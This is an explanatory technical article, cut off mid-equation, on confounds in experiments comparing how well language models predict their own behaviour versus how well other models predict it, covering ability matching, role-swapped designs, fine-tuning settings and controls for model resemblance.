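# Confounds in self-prediction versus cross-prediction experiments on language models

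## What the experiment does and what its result is meant to show

A self-prediction experiment tests whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Researchers train two models, called predictors, on records of how one of them, the target, responded to prompts. Each predictor then guesses the target's responses to new prompts, and the researchers count how often it is right. If the target predicts itself better than the other model does, researchers often take the difference as evidence of privileged access, which is information about a model that the model itself can use but an equally informed outsider cannot.

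The term comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by what you do and say. Whether language models have anything comparable matters because people would like to ask them about their goals, beliefs and likely behaviour. An answer that depends on the model's internal states could tell the questioner much more than one that any well-read observer could have produced.

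### Fine-tuning, temperature and held-out data

A language model's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which developers first set through long training on text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on selected examples, each pairing a prompt with a desired output. It adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. This can teach the model a task it used to do badly, but it can also change behaviour that the researcher didn't intend to change. This is a problem in self-prediction experiments, because the model being trained is also the model being studied.

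Given a prompt, a model computes a score $z_i$ for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature. At $T = 1$ the software draws the next token according to the model's probabilities. As $T$ falls towards zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, and "temperature 0" in practice means always picking that token. Suppose a model prompted to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always outputs "cat". Researchers therefore sample at temperature 0 when they want a single response per prompt to use as the right answer.

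Held-out data is data that the researchers keep out of training and use for testing. A predictor that had only memorised its training items would fail on it. Testing on kinds of prompt that were absent from training is a stronger test than using new prompts of a familiar kind.

Temperature also shows why the experiment needs a second model, since a correct self-report is weak evidence of introspection until someone has checked whether another model gets it right too. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song and colleagues gave other models the same prompt and sentence and asked them to judge the temperature. The other models could infer it from the text, and according to the summary in *In-Context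 Neurofeedback*, reflecting on itself gave the original model no advantage in accuracy.

### The procedure

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set out the design that this literature keeps returning to. They posted the preprint in October 2024, and the revised *Looking Inward* of Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They worked with GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B ("Llama 70B"), looking for models that behave differently on the chosen tasks while having otherwise similar capabilities. With Llama 70B as the target and GPT-4o as the outsider, the steps are these:

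1. The researchers give Llama 70B a large set of prompts and record its answers at temperature 0. What a target outputs when it receives the prompt itself is its object-level behaviour.
2. From each answer they extract a behaviour property, such as its second character.
3. They write a hypothetical question, which quotes the prompt and asks for that property of the answer the model would give.
4. They fine-tune Llama 70B on about 30,000 pairs of hypothetical question and correct property. The result is the self-trained model, M1 in the paper.
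5. This fine-tuning slightly changes how Llama 70B answers ordinary prompts, so they take the behaviour of M1, build the same kind of pairs from it, and fine-tune GPT-4o on those. The result is the cross-trained model, M2.
6. They put hypothetical questions from unseen datasets to both models and score the replies against what M1 actually does.

In the six training datasets, the target completes sentences from Wikipedia, continues lists of countries and of colours, chooses between options in scenarios about wealth and about power, and answers multiple-choice science questions. In the six test datasets, it writes the next sentence of a story, gives the next item in lists of animals and of English words, makes choices about short-term reward and about self-preservation, and answers questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The researchers generated up to 3,000 prompts per task and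 picked 1,000 per task for fine-tuning. These 6,000 prompts yield about 30,000 items, presumably because each answer has several properties.

Those properties include the first, second or third character or word of the answer, whether the answer starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether a choice fits a description such as "wealth-seeking", and whether the answer falls within a given set of options. The test uses new datasets, but Binder and colleagues state in the preprint that it covers the same properties as training. For example, a predictor learns to give the second character of a Wikipedia completion and then has to give the second character of an animal's name.

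The researchers ask about a property of the output because a model asked simply "what would you output?" could ignore the text around the quoted prompt and answer the prompt as usual. Asking for the second character adds a step. The researchers also forbid chain-of-thought, the practice of writing out reasoning before the answer, because a model that could write "Lion" first could easily copy the "i". Without chain-of-thought, it has to work out both the answer and the property before it writes anything.

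### One item from prompt to score

One training item in the ICLR version uses the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", which the target answers with "Togo". The hypothetical question quotes this prompt after the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and asks for the second character of the response. Fine-tuning trains the predictor to reply "o". How much the predictor learns about the target from one item depends on the property the question asks for. Many answers have "o" as their second character, but asking for the first word would reveal "Togo" in full, and one of the paper's example prompts asks for the entire response.

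If the test prompt is "What's the next animal? sheep, lion, cow" and the self-trained Llama 70B outputs "horse" when given it directly, the correct property is again "o". In a separate conversation that doesn't include the word "horse", the researchers give the self-trained model the hypothetical question. It scores one if it outputs "o". They give the cross-trained GPT-4o the same question. If GPT-4o predicts "pig" and outputs "i", it scores zero. If it predicts "goat" and outputs "o", it scores one, because "goat" and "horse" share a second letter. A predictor can therefore get the property right without predicting the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of items on which the property matches.

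The question refers to "your" response in both cases, although the correct answer for GPT-4o is about Llama 70B's response. In the ICLR version, Binder and colleagues added a check in which the training prompts refer to "another model" instead, and cross-prediction did not improve significantly.

The researchers drop an item if the target refuses the original prompt or breaks its format, since no prediction could be right. If a predictor refuses the hypothetical question, they count the reply as wrong. Fine-tuned models nearly always comply, so counting refusals as wrong hardly affects the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models. It does affect comparisons with models that haven't been fine-tuned, which refuse about half of the hypothetical questions. In the ICLR version, Llama 70B's self-prediction accuracy rises from 26.4% before fine-tuning to 48.5% after, and some of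 that rise must come from the model learning to reply at all.

### The baseline and the main result

Raw accuracy means little without a standard of comparison. If a target produces even numbers 80% of the time, a predictor that always says "even" scores 80% and knows nothing about any particular prompt. The most-common-answer baseline is the accuracy of exactly this strategy:

$$b = \max_v \; \frac{\text{number of prompts on which the property has value } v}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

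Binder and colleagues calculate $b$ separately for each target, dataset and property, and they count self-prediction as a failure if it doesn't beat $b$. The separate calculation matters because the properties differ so much in difficulty. In the ICLR figures, the self-trained Llama 70B is right 89.3% of the time about whether its choice falls within a set of options, but only 6.2% of the time about the third word of its answer. The untrained model was already right 84.6% of the time on the first property, so training added only 4.7 percentage points. Because of these differences, an average over all properties depends heavily on which properties it includes, and two averages are comparable only if they cover the same items.

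On the held-out datasets, the self-trained Llama 70B predicts its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, and the cross-trained GPT-4o predicts Llama 70B with 31.8%. Both figures are the same in the preprint and in the ICLR version. The self-prediction advantage is the accuracy of the self-trained model minus that of the cross-trained model on the same target:

$$A(M_1 \rightarrow M_1) - A(M_2 \rightarrow M_1) = 48.5 - 31.8 = 16.7 \text{ points}$$

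GPT-4o, the outside predictor, was generally the more capable model, so a lack of ability is not the most obvious explanation for the result.

### What counts as introspection

Binder and colleagues define introspection as a model's ability to access facts about itself that do not follow, logically or inductively, from its training data alone. To make this testable, they count a model M1 as accessing a fact F by introspection if M1 reports F correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and receives the same question, does not report F. This definition excludes certain sources for the fact but does not specify how M1 accesses it.

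The fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 is not introspective, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true of GPT-4o, but it is probably not introspective either, because the model probably learned it from fine-tuning data or its prompt. The preprint's third example, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication", might be introspective, unless the training data contained many corrections of the model's arithmetic from which another model could draw the same conclusion.

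The two versions of the paper differ on how the conditions relate to the definition. In the preprint, Binder and colleagues present the conditions as a more precise form of the definition, and let M2 use M1's training data both for fine-tuning and as examples in its prompt. In the ICLR version, they call the conditions a closely related criterion and concede in a footnote that M2's failure to predict F does not prove that F cannot be derived from the data. The concession was needed because almost nothing counts as introspection under a strict reading of the definition. Anyone with the training data, the starting weights, the training procedure and enough computing power could rebuild the model and check the answer. The workable question is whether a capable outsider actually derives the answer, and that depends on which outsider the researchers choose and what they give it.

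The criterion requires M2 to have M1's training data, which for Llama 70B means everything that went into the model. In the experiment, GPT-4o gets only about 30,000 properties of Llama 70B's short answers. Binder and colleagues say openly that they assume such samples are roughly equivalent for this purpose. The assumption has some merit, since records of behaviour are far more relevant to the question than a vast amount of web text, and no outside team could train GPT-4o on all of Llama's data anyway. But a habit of Llama's might follow from its full training data and still leave too few traces in those 30,000 items for another model to detect. Llama would then predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does because of a fact that is not introspective under the definition. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly objects that an imitator with a finite set of fine-tuning examples is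 a relatively weak control.

The ICLR version is more cautious in other places too. Its abstract presents the main result as evidence for privileged access, where the preprint had "introspection". The preprint's section on alternative explanations uses the phrase "consider and exclude", whereas the ICLR section only considers them, although the paper's introduction still refers to rejecting them. The ICLR version also leaves out an unfavourable result from the preprint, in which Llama 70B had no advantage over GPT-4o at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"

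### From the gap to privileged access

The argument is that both predictors learned from the same kind and number of examples, so both could have learned whatever those examples teach. Since the self-trained model still does better, it must be using something else, most obviously information about itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates this argument in almost the same terms but describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats the comparison as the standard test for privileged access but finds that the cross-trained models match the self-trained ones on a different prediction task.

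The argument needs four premises.

- Both predictors must have the same target. They have to face the same prompts and match the same answers. If GPT-4o learned from records of Llama 70B as it was before fine-tuning and the researchers then scored it on Llama 70B as it is afterwards, GPT-4o would lose points for describing a model that no longer exists.
- They must have equal evidence about the target, in amount and in content. This covers what a model brings to the experiment as well as what it gets there. A target that had read a great deal about its own habits during its original training would start ahead.
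- They must be equally able to learn from that evidence. General strength does not guarantee this. The predictors went through different fine-tuning services, and OpenAI does not disclose its method, so one of them may simply have learned more per example.
- The self-trained model must have no other route to the right answer that the outsider lacks.

The argument depends most on its last premise. *Would this change your answer?* gives the logic of the test in one direction: if the target has privileged access, the self-trained model should outperform the cross-trained one. Finding no gap therefore counts against privileged access. Inferring privileged access from a gap requires the reverse conditional, which does not follow from the first and holds only if nothing else could have produced the gap.

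Even a real advantage in self-prediction would not show how the model predicts its own behavior. It may run the quoted prompt internally and read the property off the result. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) accepts this process as privileged access but not as a representation of the model's own states.

The rival explanations each attack one or more of the premises, or the measurement itself:

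- Unequal ability. The outsider may be worse at this type of question whichever model it has to predict. Binder and colleagues answer this by also training pairs of models in the opposite direction.
- Resemblance. A predictor can skip the hypothetical wrapping, work out the property of its own answer to the quoted prompt, and be right whenever its answer agrees with the target's. No model's answers agree with the target's more than the target's own. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions and does not think it demonstrates explicit awareness of its own processing, a reading that sits somewhere between resemblance and introspection.
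- Unequal evidence. The outsider might catch up with more examples or fuller ones, though Binder and colleagues find that its accuracy levels off as they add data. The target might also have memorised facts about itself beforehand. Against this they point to the weak self-prediction of untrained models.
- Behavioural drift. Training a model to predict itself changes its behaviour, so the size of the gap can depend on whether the researchers score predictions against old or new answers. A further experiment by Binder and colleagues, which deliberately alters the target's behaviour, bears on this.
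- Greater predictability. Fine-tuning may make the target's answers more uniform. Its accuracy at predicting itself would then rise without any gain in self-knowledge.
- The choice of questions. Where the two models nearly always give the same answers, an outsider can predict the target by answering for itself, and a real advantage has no room to show. Where the wording of the prompt gives the property away, success needs no access to anything internal. Singh and colleagues found this problem in another kind of introspection test, in which simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

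## Matching the two models in ability

GPT-4o may have trailed Llama 70B by 16.7 points simply because it is worse at hypothetical questions in general, whichever model they are about.

### How a mismatch produces a gap

The most obvious difference between two models is size, since larger models can usually do more steps of reasoning before they write. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, also matters. If "horse" is a single token for one model, that model never receives the letters separately and must have learned the spelling in training. Another model's tokenizer may split the word in two. A question about the word's second character can then be harder for one model than the other, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

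In a related experiment, a difference in architecture caused most of the gap between a model describing itself and another model describing it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate a given direction in the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. The explaining model receives the direction itself, as a list of 4,096 numbers. Llama 3.1 70B works with lists of 8,192 numbers, so the researchers had to add a conversion layer. When that layer started from random values, the 70B model's descriptions scored 63.9 out of 100, against 76.0 for the 8B model describing itself. When the researchers first trained the layer to line up the two models' internal states, the 70B model scored 74.1, so about five-sixths of the gap had come from how it received the direction. Li and colleagues read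 this as evidence that similar internal states help one model explain another, but it also means that a gap between models with different architectures may partly reflect how they receive the input.

Researchers often respond to this worry by choosing an outsider that is stronger than the target. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this control in a different design, where a third model tries to predict a target's behaviour with the help of an explanation. It reports that the target's own explanations helped more than those from other model families, even when the other models were stronger.

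This is only a partial answer, because the stronger model was judged stronger on other tasks. As evidence that GPT-4o is more capable than Llama 70B, Binder and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between chatbot replies. A model can win those votes and still be bad at predicting the second character of a word that hasn't been written yet.

### Swapping the roles

A better control is to run the experiment in both directions. If GPT-4o is simply a poor predictor, it should also lose to Llama 70B when GPT-4o is the target. Binder and colleagues trained both models on both targets and got these accuracies on the held-out datasets, in per cent:

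| Predictor | Target: Llama 70B | Target: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it. To get a single estimate of the advantage, suppose that the accuracy of predictor $p$ on target $t$ is a sum:

$$A_{p,t} = s_p + d_t + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[p = t]$$

Here $s_p$ is the predictor's general skill and $d_t$ is the effect of the target's difficulty (higher for a target that is easier to predict). The last term adds $\delta$ when the predictor and the target are the same model, and nothing otherwise. Writing L for Llama 70B and G for GPT-4o, add the two self-predictions and subtract the two cross-predictions:

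$$(s_L + d_L + \delta) + (s_G + d_G + \delta) - (s_G + d_L) - (s_L + d_G) = 2\delta$$

Every skill and difficulty term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. With the measured accuracies,

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(48.5 + 49.4 - 31.8 - 36.6) = 14.75 \text{ points}$$

This is also the average of the two self-prediction advantages, 16.7 points for Llama 70B and 12.8 for GPT-4o. Under the same assumptions, half the difference between them is the difference in skill, 1.95 points in favour of Llama 70B. So GPT-4o, the generally stronger model, seems to have been the slightly weaker predictor here, and the one-directional comparison overstated the advantage a little.

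The correction can be much larger. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a target model's answer would change without a hint, and to what. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1%, a gap of 25.3 points. Llama was right about itself 63.8% of the time and Qwen was right about Llama 56.7%, a gap of only 7.1 points. A study with only one target could have reported either gap as the advantage. The formula gives an advantage of 16.2 points and a skill difference of 9.1 points in Qwen's favour.

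Effects specific to one pairing of predictor and target, including resemblance between the models, do not cancel. For example, if GPT-4o's style of answer is unusually hard for Llama 70B to learn, for a reason that affects neither Llama's other predictions nor other models' predictions of GPT-4o, the calculation counts half of the resulting loss in performance as self-prediction advantage.

The two-by-two table also can't give a separate $\delta$ for each model, as an early version of the design shows. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with identical architecture but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned both to predict which trivia questions A could answer, and separately which ones B could answer. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a question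 the target can answer above one it can't. The two predictors tied at 0.863 when predicting A's knowledge, but B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846 when predicting B's.

Kadavath and colleagues called the result mixed but encouraging. It fits two explanations equally well. Either only B has an advantage in predicting itself, or both models have a self-prediction advantage of 0.013 and B is also the better predictor by 0.013. In the second case, the two effects cancel on A's questions and add up on B's.

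### Floors and ceilings

The calculation assumes that skill and difficulty add up, which fails when accuracy gets close to a limit. Take two invented models and a yes/no property for which the most-common-answer baseline is 50% on both targets. Model A is 20 points more skilled than model B, and A is also 30 points easier to predict. Neither has any advantage in predicting itself. The sum would give:

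| Predictor | Target: A | Target: B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 40 (measured: 50) |

With 40 in the last cell, $\delta$ is zero, as it should be. But a trained predictor that has learned nothing else can still give the most common answer, so B scores 50 on itself instead of 40. This floor alone raises $\delta$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(90 + 50 - 70 - 60) = 5$ points.

A ceiling can hide part of a real advantage in the same way. Suppose both cross-predictions score 85, and without any self-advantage A would score 95 on itself and B would score 75. A self-advantage of 10 points would raise those self-prediction scores to 105 and 85, but A can't score above 100, so the estimated advantage is only 7.5 points.

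In the first example, A is the better predictor of both targets. A floor or ceiling can shrink the gap between two predictors but can't reverse their order. So when each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, as in the results of Binder and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, a floor or ceiling can't fully explain the result for a single property. This argument is weaker for averages over many properties, because one predictor may be better at characters and the other at yes/no questions, with floors in different places for the two targets. Researchers should therefore do the calculation separately for each property. Binder and colleagues report that the advantage holds across most datasets and properties for every model except GPT-3.5.

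### The GPT-3.5 exception

GPT-3.5's advantage on the unseen tasks was 0.8 points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but much smaller than the other models' advantages. On new prompts from the tasks used in training, it had no advantage. It predicted itself with 37.5% accuracy, and more capable models predicted it better than it did. Binder and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 struggled with several properties, including the second character, and suspect that it can't do the necessary reasoning without writing it out.

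That explanation is plausible. A model might have perfect access to its own first step, the answer "horse", but get no benefit because it can't do the second step, from "horse" to "o". In the equation, $\delta$ would then depend on $s_p$, and a model below some minimum skill would show no advantage, whatever it had access to. A null result from a weak model is therefore poor evidence against privileged access.

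Any null result could be explained by saying that the model was too weak. Researchers can test this explanation by putting the target's actual answer in the prompt and asking the predictor for the property, again without chain-of-thought. A model that fails this easier test can't show self-knowledge on that property. If it passes and still has no advantage in predicting itself, weakness at extracting the property doesn't explain the null result.

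### Fine-tuning methods and learning rates

Binder and colleagues also had to train their predictors differently. They fine-tuned Llama 70B through a company called Fireworks, which uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The number $r$ is the rank. A square matrix with 8,192 rows contains about 67 million weights, while a correction of rank 32, the value used for Llama 70B, contains about 524,000, or 0.8% as many. OpenAI's method might be LoRA, full fine-tuning (which changes all the weights) or something else.

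The researchers trained both predictors for one epoch, a single pass through the data, which limits memorisation. The batch size, the number of examples per update, was 16 for Llama and 20 for the OpenAI models. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was Fireworks' default of 0.00002 for Llama. For the OpenAI models, the researchers used a value of 2 (presumably a multiplier on OpenAI's default), carried over from earlier runs without tuning.

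The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning may matter less than the learning rate. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own internal features, and it scored 76.0 with LoRA and 76.2 with full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the methods on nine models and four datasets. With tuned learning rates, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, but its best learning rate was about 0.001, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

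A badly chosen learning rate can create a difference between predictors that is unrelated to the information they have. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on classifying the safety of prompts. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.06 points. LoRA's validation accuracy was 3.4 points lower at its fixed rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning's was only 0.2 points lower.

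Llama 70B's learning rate was a fiftieth of the best LoRA rate that O'Neill and colleagues found. They used a different LoRA rank and different data, and their largest Llama had 8 billion parameters, so the difference in learning rates doesn't show that Llama 70B was undertrained. But nobody knows how much better either predictor would have done with tuning.

Running both directions removes the problem if a bad learning rate lowers a predictor's accuracy by the same amount on both targets, but it may not. A predictor that has learned little about its target may give its own answer to the quoted prompt, which favours self-prediction. Undertraining would then inflate the self-prediction advantage in both directions, and swapping the roles wouldn't reveal it.

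A fair search would therefore tune each combination of predictor and target separately, giving each the same number of attempts. It would start with the learning rate. For one variant of LoRA, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 16.1% when the researchers fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 and tuned only the batch size, compared with about 20.6% when they fixed the batch size and tuned the learning rate. The range of learning rates should be wide enough that the best value isn't at either end. O'Neill and colleagues searched from 0.00003 to 0.003 for LoRA.

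Researchers should choose the setting that best predicts the target on validation prompts, keep the test datasets out of the search, and repeat the chosen setting with several random seeds. They can use validation loss, which is higher when the predictor gives less probability to the correct outputs, to choose among one predictor's settings. They shouldn't use it to compare predictors from different families, because O'Neill and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably rank their quality.

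Giving both predictors the same training settings is simpler. *Would this change your answer?* reports a null result from a two-directional test that trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with identical settings on 23,944 examples per target. Identical settings can still suit one model better than the other, but the risk looks modest for this pair because O'Neill and colleagues found nearly the same best LoRA learning rate for the Qwen3 and Llama families.

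### More than two models

With two models, the equation fits any four accuracies exactly, so the data cannot be used to test the additive assumption. Three models give nine accuracies, six of them from cross-prediction. Researchers can use those six alone to estimate each predictor's skill and each target's difficulty, and then calculate what each model would score on itself without any special advantage. Comparing this with its actual score gives each model its own $\delta$. One degree of freedom remains to test the additive assumption, and with four models there are five. A larger grid also makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual pairing.

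Binder and colleagues worked with four models but fine-tuned GPT-4 on only some of the others because of limited computing power. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict their own correctness, and always uses complete grids because LoRA may suit some architectures and sizes better than others. It also includes a closely matched pair, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, which have the same number of layers and internal width.

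Even a large grid of unrelated models cannot separate the benefit of self-knowledge from the benefit of sharing an exact architecture, tokenizer and training history, because each model shares all of these only with itself. The grid also needs models closely related to the target. In their work on internal features, Li and colleagues chose outsiders that each differed from Llama 3.1 8B in as few respects as possible: its predecessor with the same architecture, its instruction-tuned version, its 70B sibling, and a Qwen model of similar size.

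## Testing whether resemblance explains the advantage

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If models generally predict similar models better, each model will predict itself best for that reason alone, and the self-prediction advantage is only the extreme case of a trend across all pairs of models. Swapping which model predicts and which is predicted doesn't remove this problem, because each model is still its own closest match.

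### How resemblance produces a gap

The same thing happens with simple statistical models. If we split a dataset at random into two halves and fit a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may well agree with each other more than either agrees with a logistic one. They agree because they have the same form and learned from similar data, not because linear regression is introspective.

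In a language model, resemblance could work through a simple strategy: the predictor answers the quoted prompt for itself and reports the property of its own answer. Let $a$ be the share of items on which the predictor's answer and the target's answer have the same property. Suppose the strategy gives the right result with probability $e$ on those items, and with a lower probability $g$, by luck, on the rest. Then

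$$\text{accuracy} = a\,e + (1-a)\,g$$

If $e$ were 60% and $g$ were 15%, an unrelated model that agrees with the target on 40% of items would score 33%. A sibling that agrees on 80% would score 51%, and the target itself, which agrees with itself on every item, would score 60%. The target would beat the unrelated model by 27 points even though all three use the same strategy.

Cross-training doesn't necessarily remove this strategy. Training on records of the target's behaviour rewards it whenever the two models agree, and a single general strategy is probably easier to learn than thousands of small differences between the models.

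Resemblance doesn't guarantee an advantage, though. The predictor also has to use its own answer and be able to extract the property from it. GPT-3.5 had no advantage on Binder and colleagues' training tasks, and *Would this change your answer?* found none for Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B, even though each model resembles itself perfectly.

### Grammar and word prediction

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models predict themselves better than similarity alone would explain. The study used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and did no fine-tuning.

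In the first experiment, each model received pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The researchers measured the model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the prompted measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, they asked the model which sentence is better, or whether each one is acceptable, and compared the log-probabilities of the possible replies. The prompted replies correspond to the predictions in a self-prediction experiment, and the direct preferences correspond to the behaviour. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they calculated the correlation between A's prompted replies and B's direct preferences. They focused on 294 sentence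 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a self-prediction advantage cannot show up on items that every model gets right.

In the second experiment, models chose between two final words for a sentence. Two of the four datasets came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other two consisted of nonsense sentences and random strings of words. These have no right answer, so models can't agree merely because they are all correct. Each dataset had 1,000 items.

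Song and colleagues measured similarity by pedigree and by behaviour. The pedigree scale has five levels: the model itself, a version with another random seed, the base or instruction-tuned counterpart, another model in the family, and an unrelated model. The behavioural measure is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, which doesn't depend on the prompted replies at all. They then fitted this regression:

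$$r(\text{Meta}_A, \text{Direct}_B) = \alpha + \beta\, r(\text{Direct}_A, \text{Direct}_B) + \kappa_{AB}$$

The term $\kappa_{AB}$ depends on the pedigree level and is zero when A and B are the same model. If models had special access to themselves, $\kappa$ would be negative for every other kind of pair, because those pairs would fall below what their similarity predicts.

Similarity mattered, with a slope $\beta$ of 0.10 for grammar and between 0.40 and 0.83 for word prediction. But $\kappa$ was close to zero for other seeds and for base and instruction-tuned counterparts. It was positive for other family members and unrelated models, at about 0.05 on grammar, so the models predicted themselves slightly less well than the trend implied. An analysis of only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, also found no significant negative $\kappa$.

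The OLMo family allows the closest comparison. At each of two sizes, it includes three versions trained on the same data in different orders, and a final model made by averaging weights. Averaging rarely works for networks that trained separately from the start, so these versions probably share most of their training. The average correlations between prompted replies and direct preferences within this family were:

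| Test | Two different OLMo models | The same OLMo model |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, items with disagreement | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all items | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, even though the middle column includes pairs of different sizes, which should have made it easier for the self-pairs to stand out.

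This is good evidence that models that haven't been fine-tuned to predict themselves don't use privileged access when they answer questions about language. It is weaker evidence about the result of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a possible reason for the different findings, along with the earlier work's lack of a control for similarity. The two studies also asked different questions. Five of Song and colleagues' eight grammar prompts ask about English, and only three ask what the model would produce. A model can answer "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" from what it has read about grammar, without using its own probabilities for the sentences. The published correlations average over all the prompts, so they could dilute an effect that exists only for questions about the model.

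*Strangers to Themselves* did ask models about themselves, and on a wider range of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Without fine-tuning, twelve models saw the exact test items and predicted their own rates. On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own measured behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models. The difference was similarly small when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general", so even the extra 0.02 doesn't seem to depend on asking the model about itself.

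### Describing internal features

Fine-tuned models are closer to the case in dispute. Li and colleagues trained models, including close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B, to describe that model's internal features. They tested each trained model on 1,550 held-out directions, and another language model judged how well each description matched a published label.

A harder test used the target's whole internal states, recorded while it processed web text. No explainer was trained on such states. In this test, a simulator model uses the description of a direction to predict where in a text that direction will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100, so the two columns of scores below are on different scales. Similarity is the correlation between the two models' activity along the target's feature directions on the same text.

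| Explaining model | Similarity to target | Held-out directions | Whole internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 100% | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 54.3% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, does as well as the target. The target clearly beats Qwen3-8B on both tests, so a study with only those two models would have reported a self-advantage of 5.9 points on the held-out directions. A straight line relating score to similarity, fitted to the four other models, predicts scores of 77.7 and 50.0 for a model with 100% similarity to the target. The target scored 76.2 and 49.7, so its results show no extra advantage from being the same model.

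Four points are too few for a precise estimate, and the similarity figures are also flawed because two networks can encode the same information along different axes. The measure uses the target's axes, so Qwen's 0.1% probably reflects mismatched axes more than a difference in what the two models represent.

Reducing this mismatch by aligning the 70B model's internal states with the target's closed about five-sixths of the gap on held-out directions. On whole internal states, alignment closed only 56% of the gap, raising the 70B model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, compared with 50.6 for the 8B model trained by the same method. The remaining gap could come from imperfect alignment or from something that alignment can't provide.

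Skill at the task matters as well as similarity. In the same experiment with Gemma 2 9B as the target, Gemma scored 43.5 when it described itself, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5, and Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. The instruction-tuned model's greater skill more than made up for any loss of similarity. If we ignored skill, Gemma would seem unusually bad at describing itself.

Li and colleagues didn't use models closely related to the target in their other two tasks. When predicting the effect of altering the target's internal states, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B was exactly right about Qwen 54.1% of the time. Resemblance could account for all of that gap, and for all of the gap in their hint results.

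### A ladder of relatives

The control for resemblance is a set of predictors at graded distances from the target. The nearest would be checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved shortly before the end of its training. Next come versions with another random seed, then siblings such as the instruction-tuned model or the previous release, and finally models from other families. The researchers cross-train every one of them on the same records of the target's behaviour and extend the equation from the two-by-two design:

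$$A_{p,t} = s_p + d_t + \beta\,\text{sim}(p,t) + \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[p=t]$$

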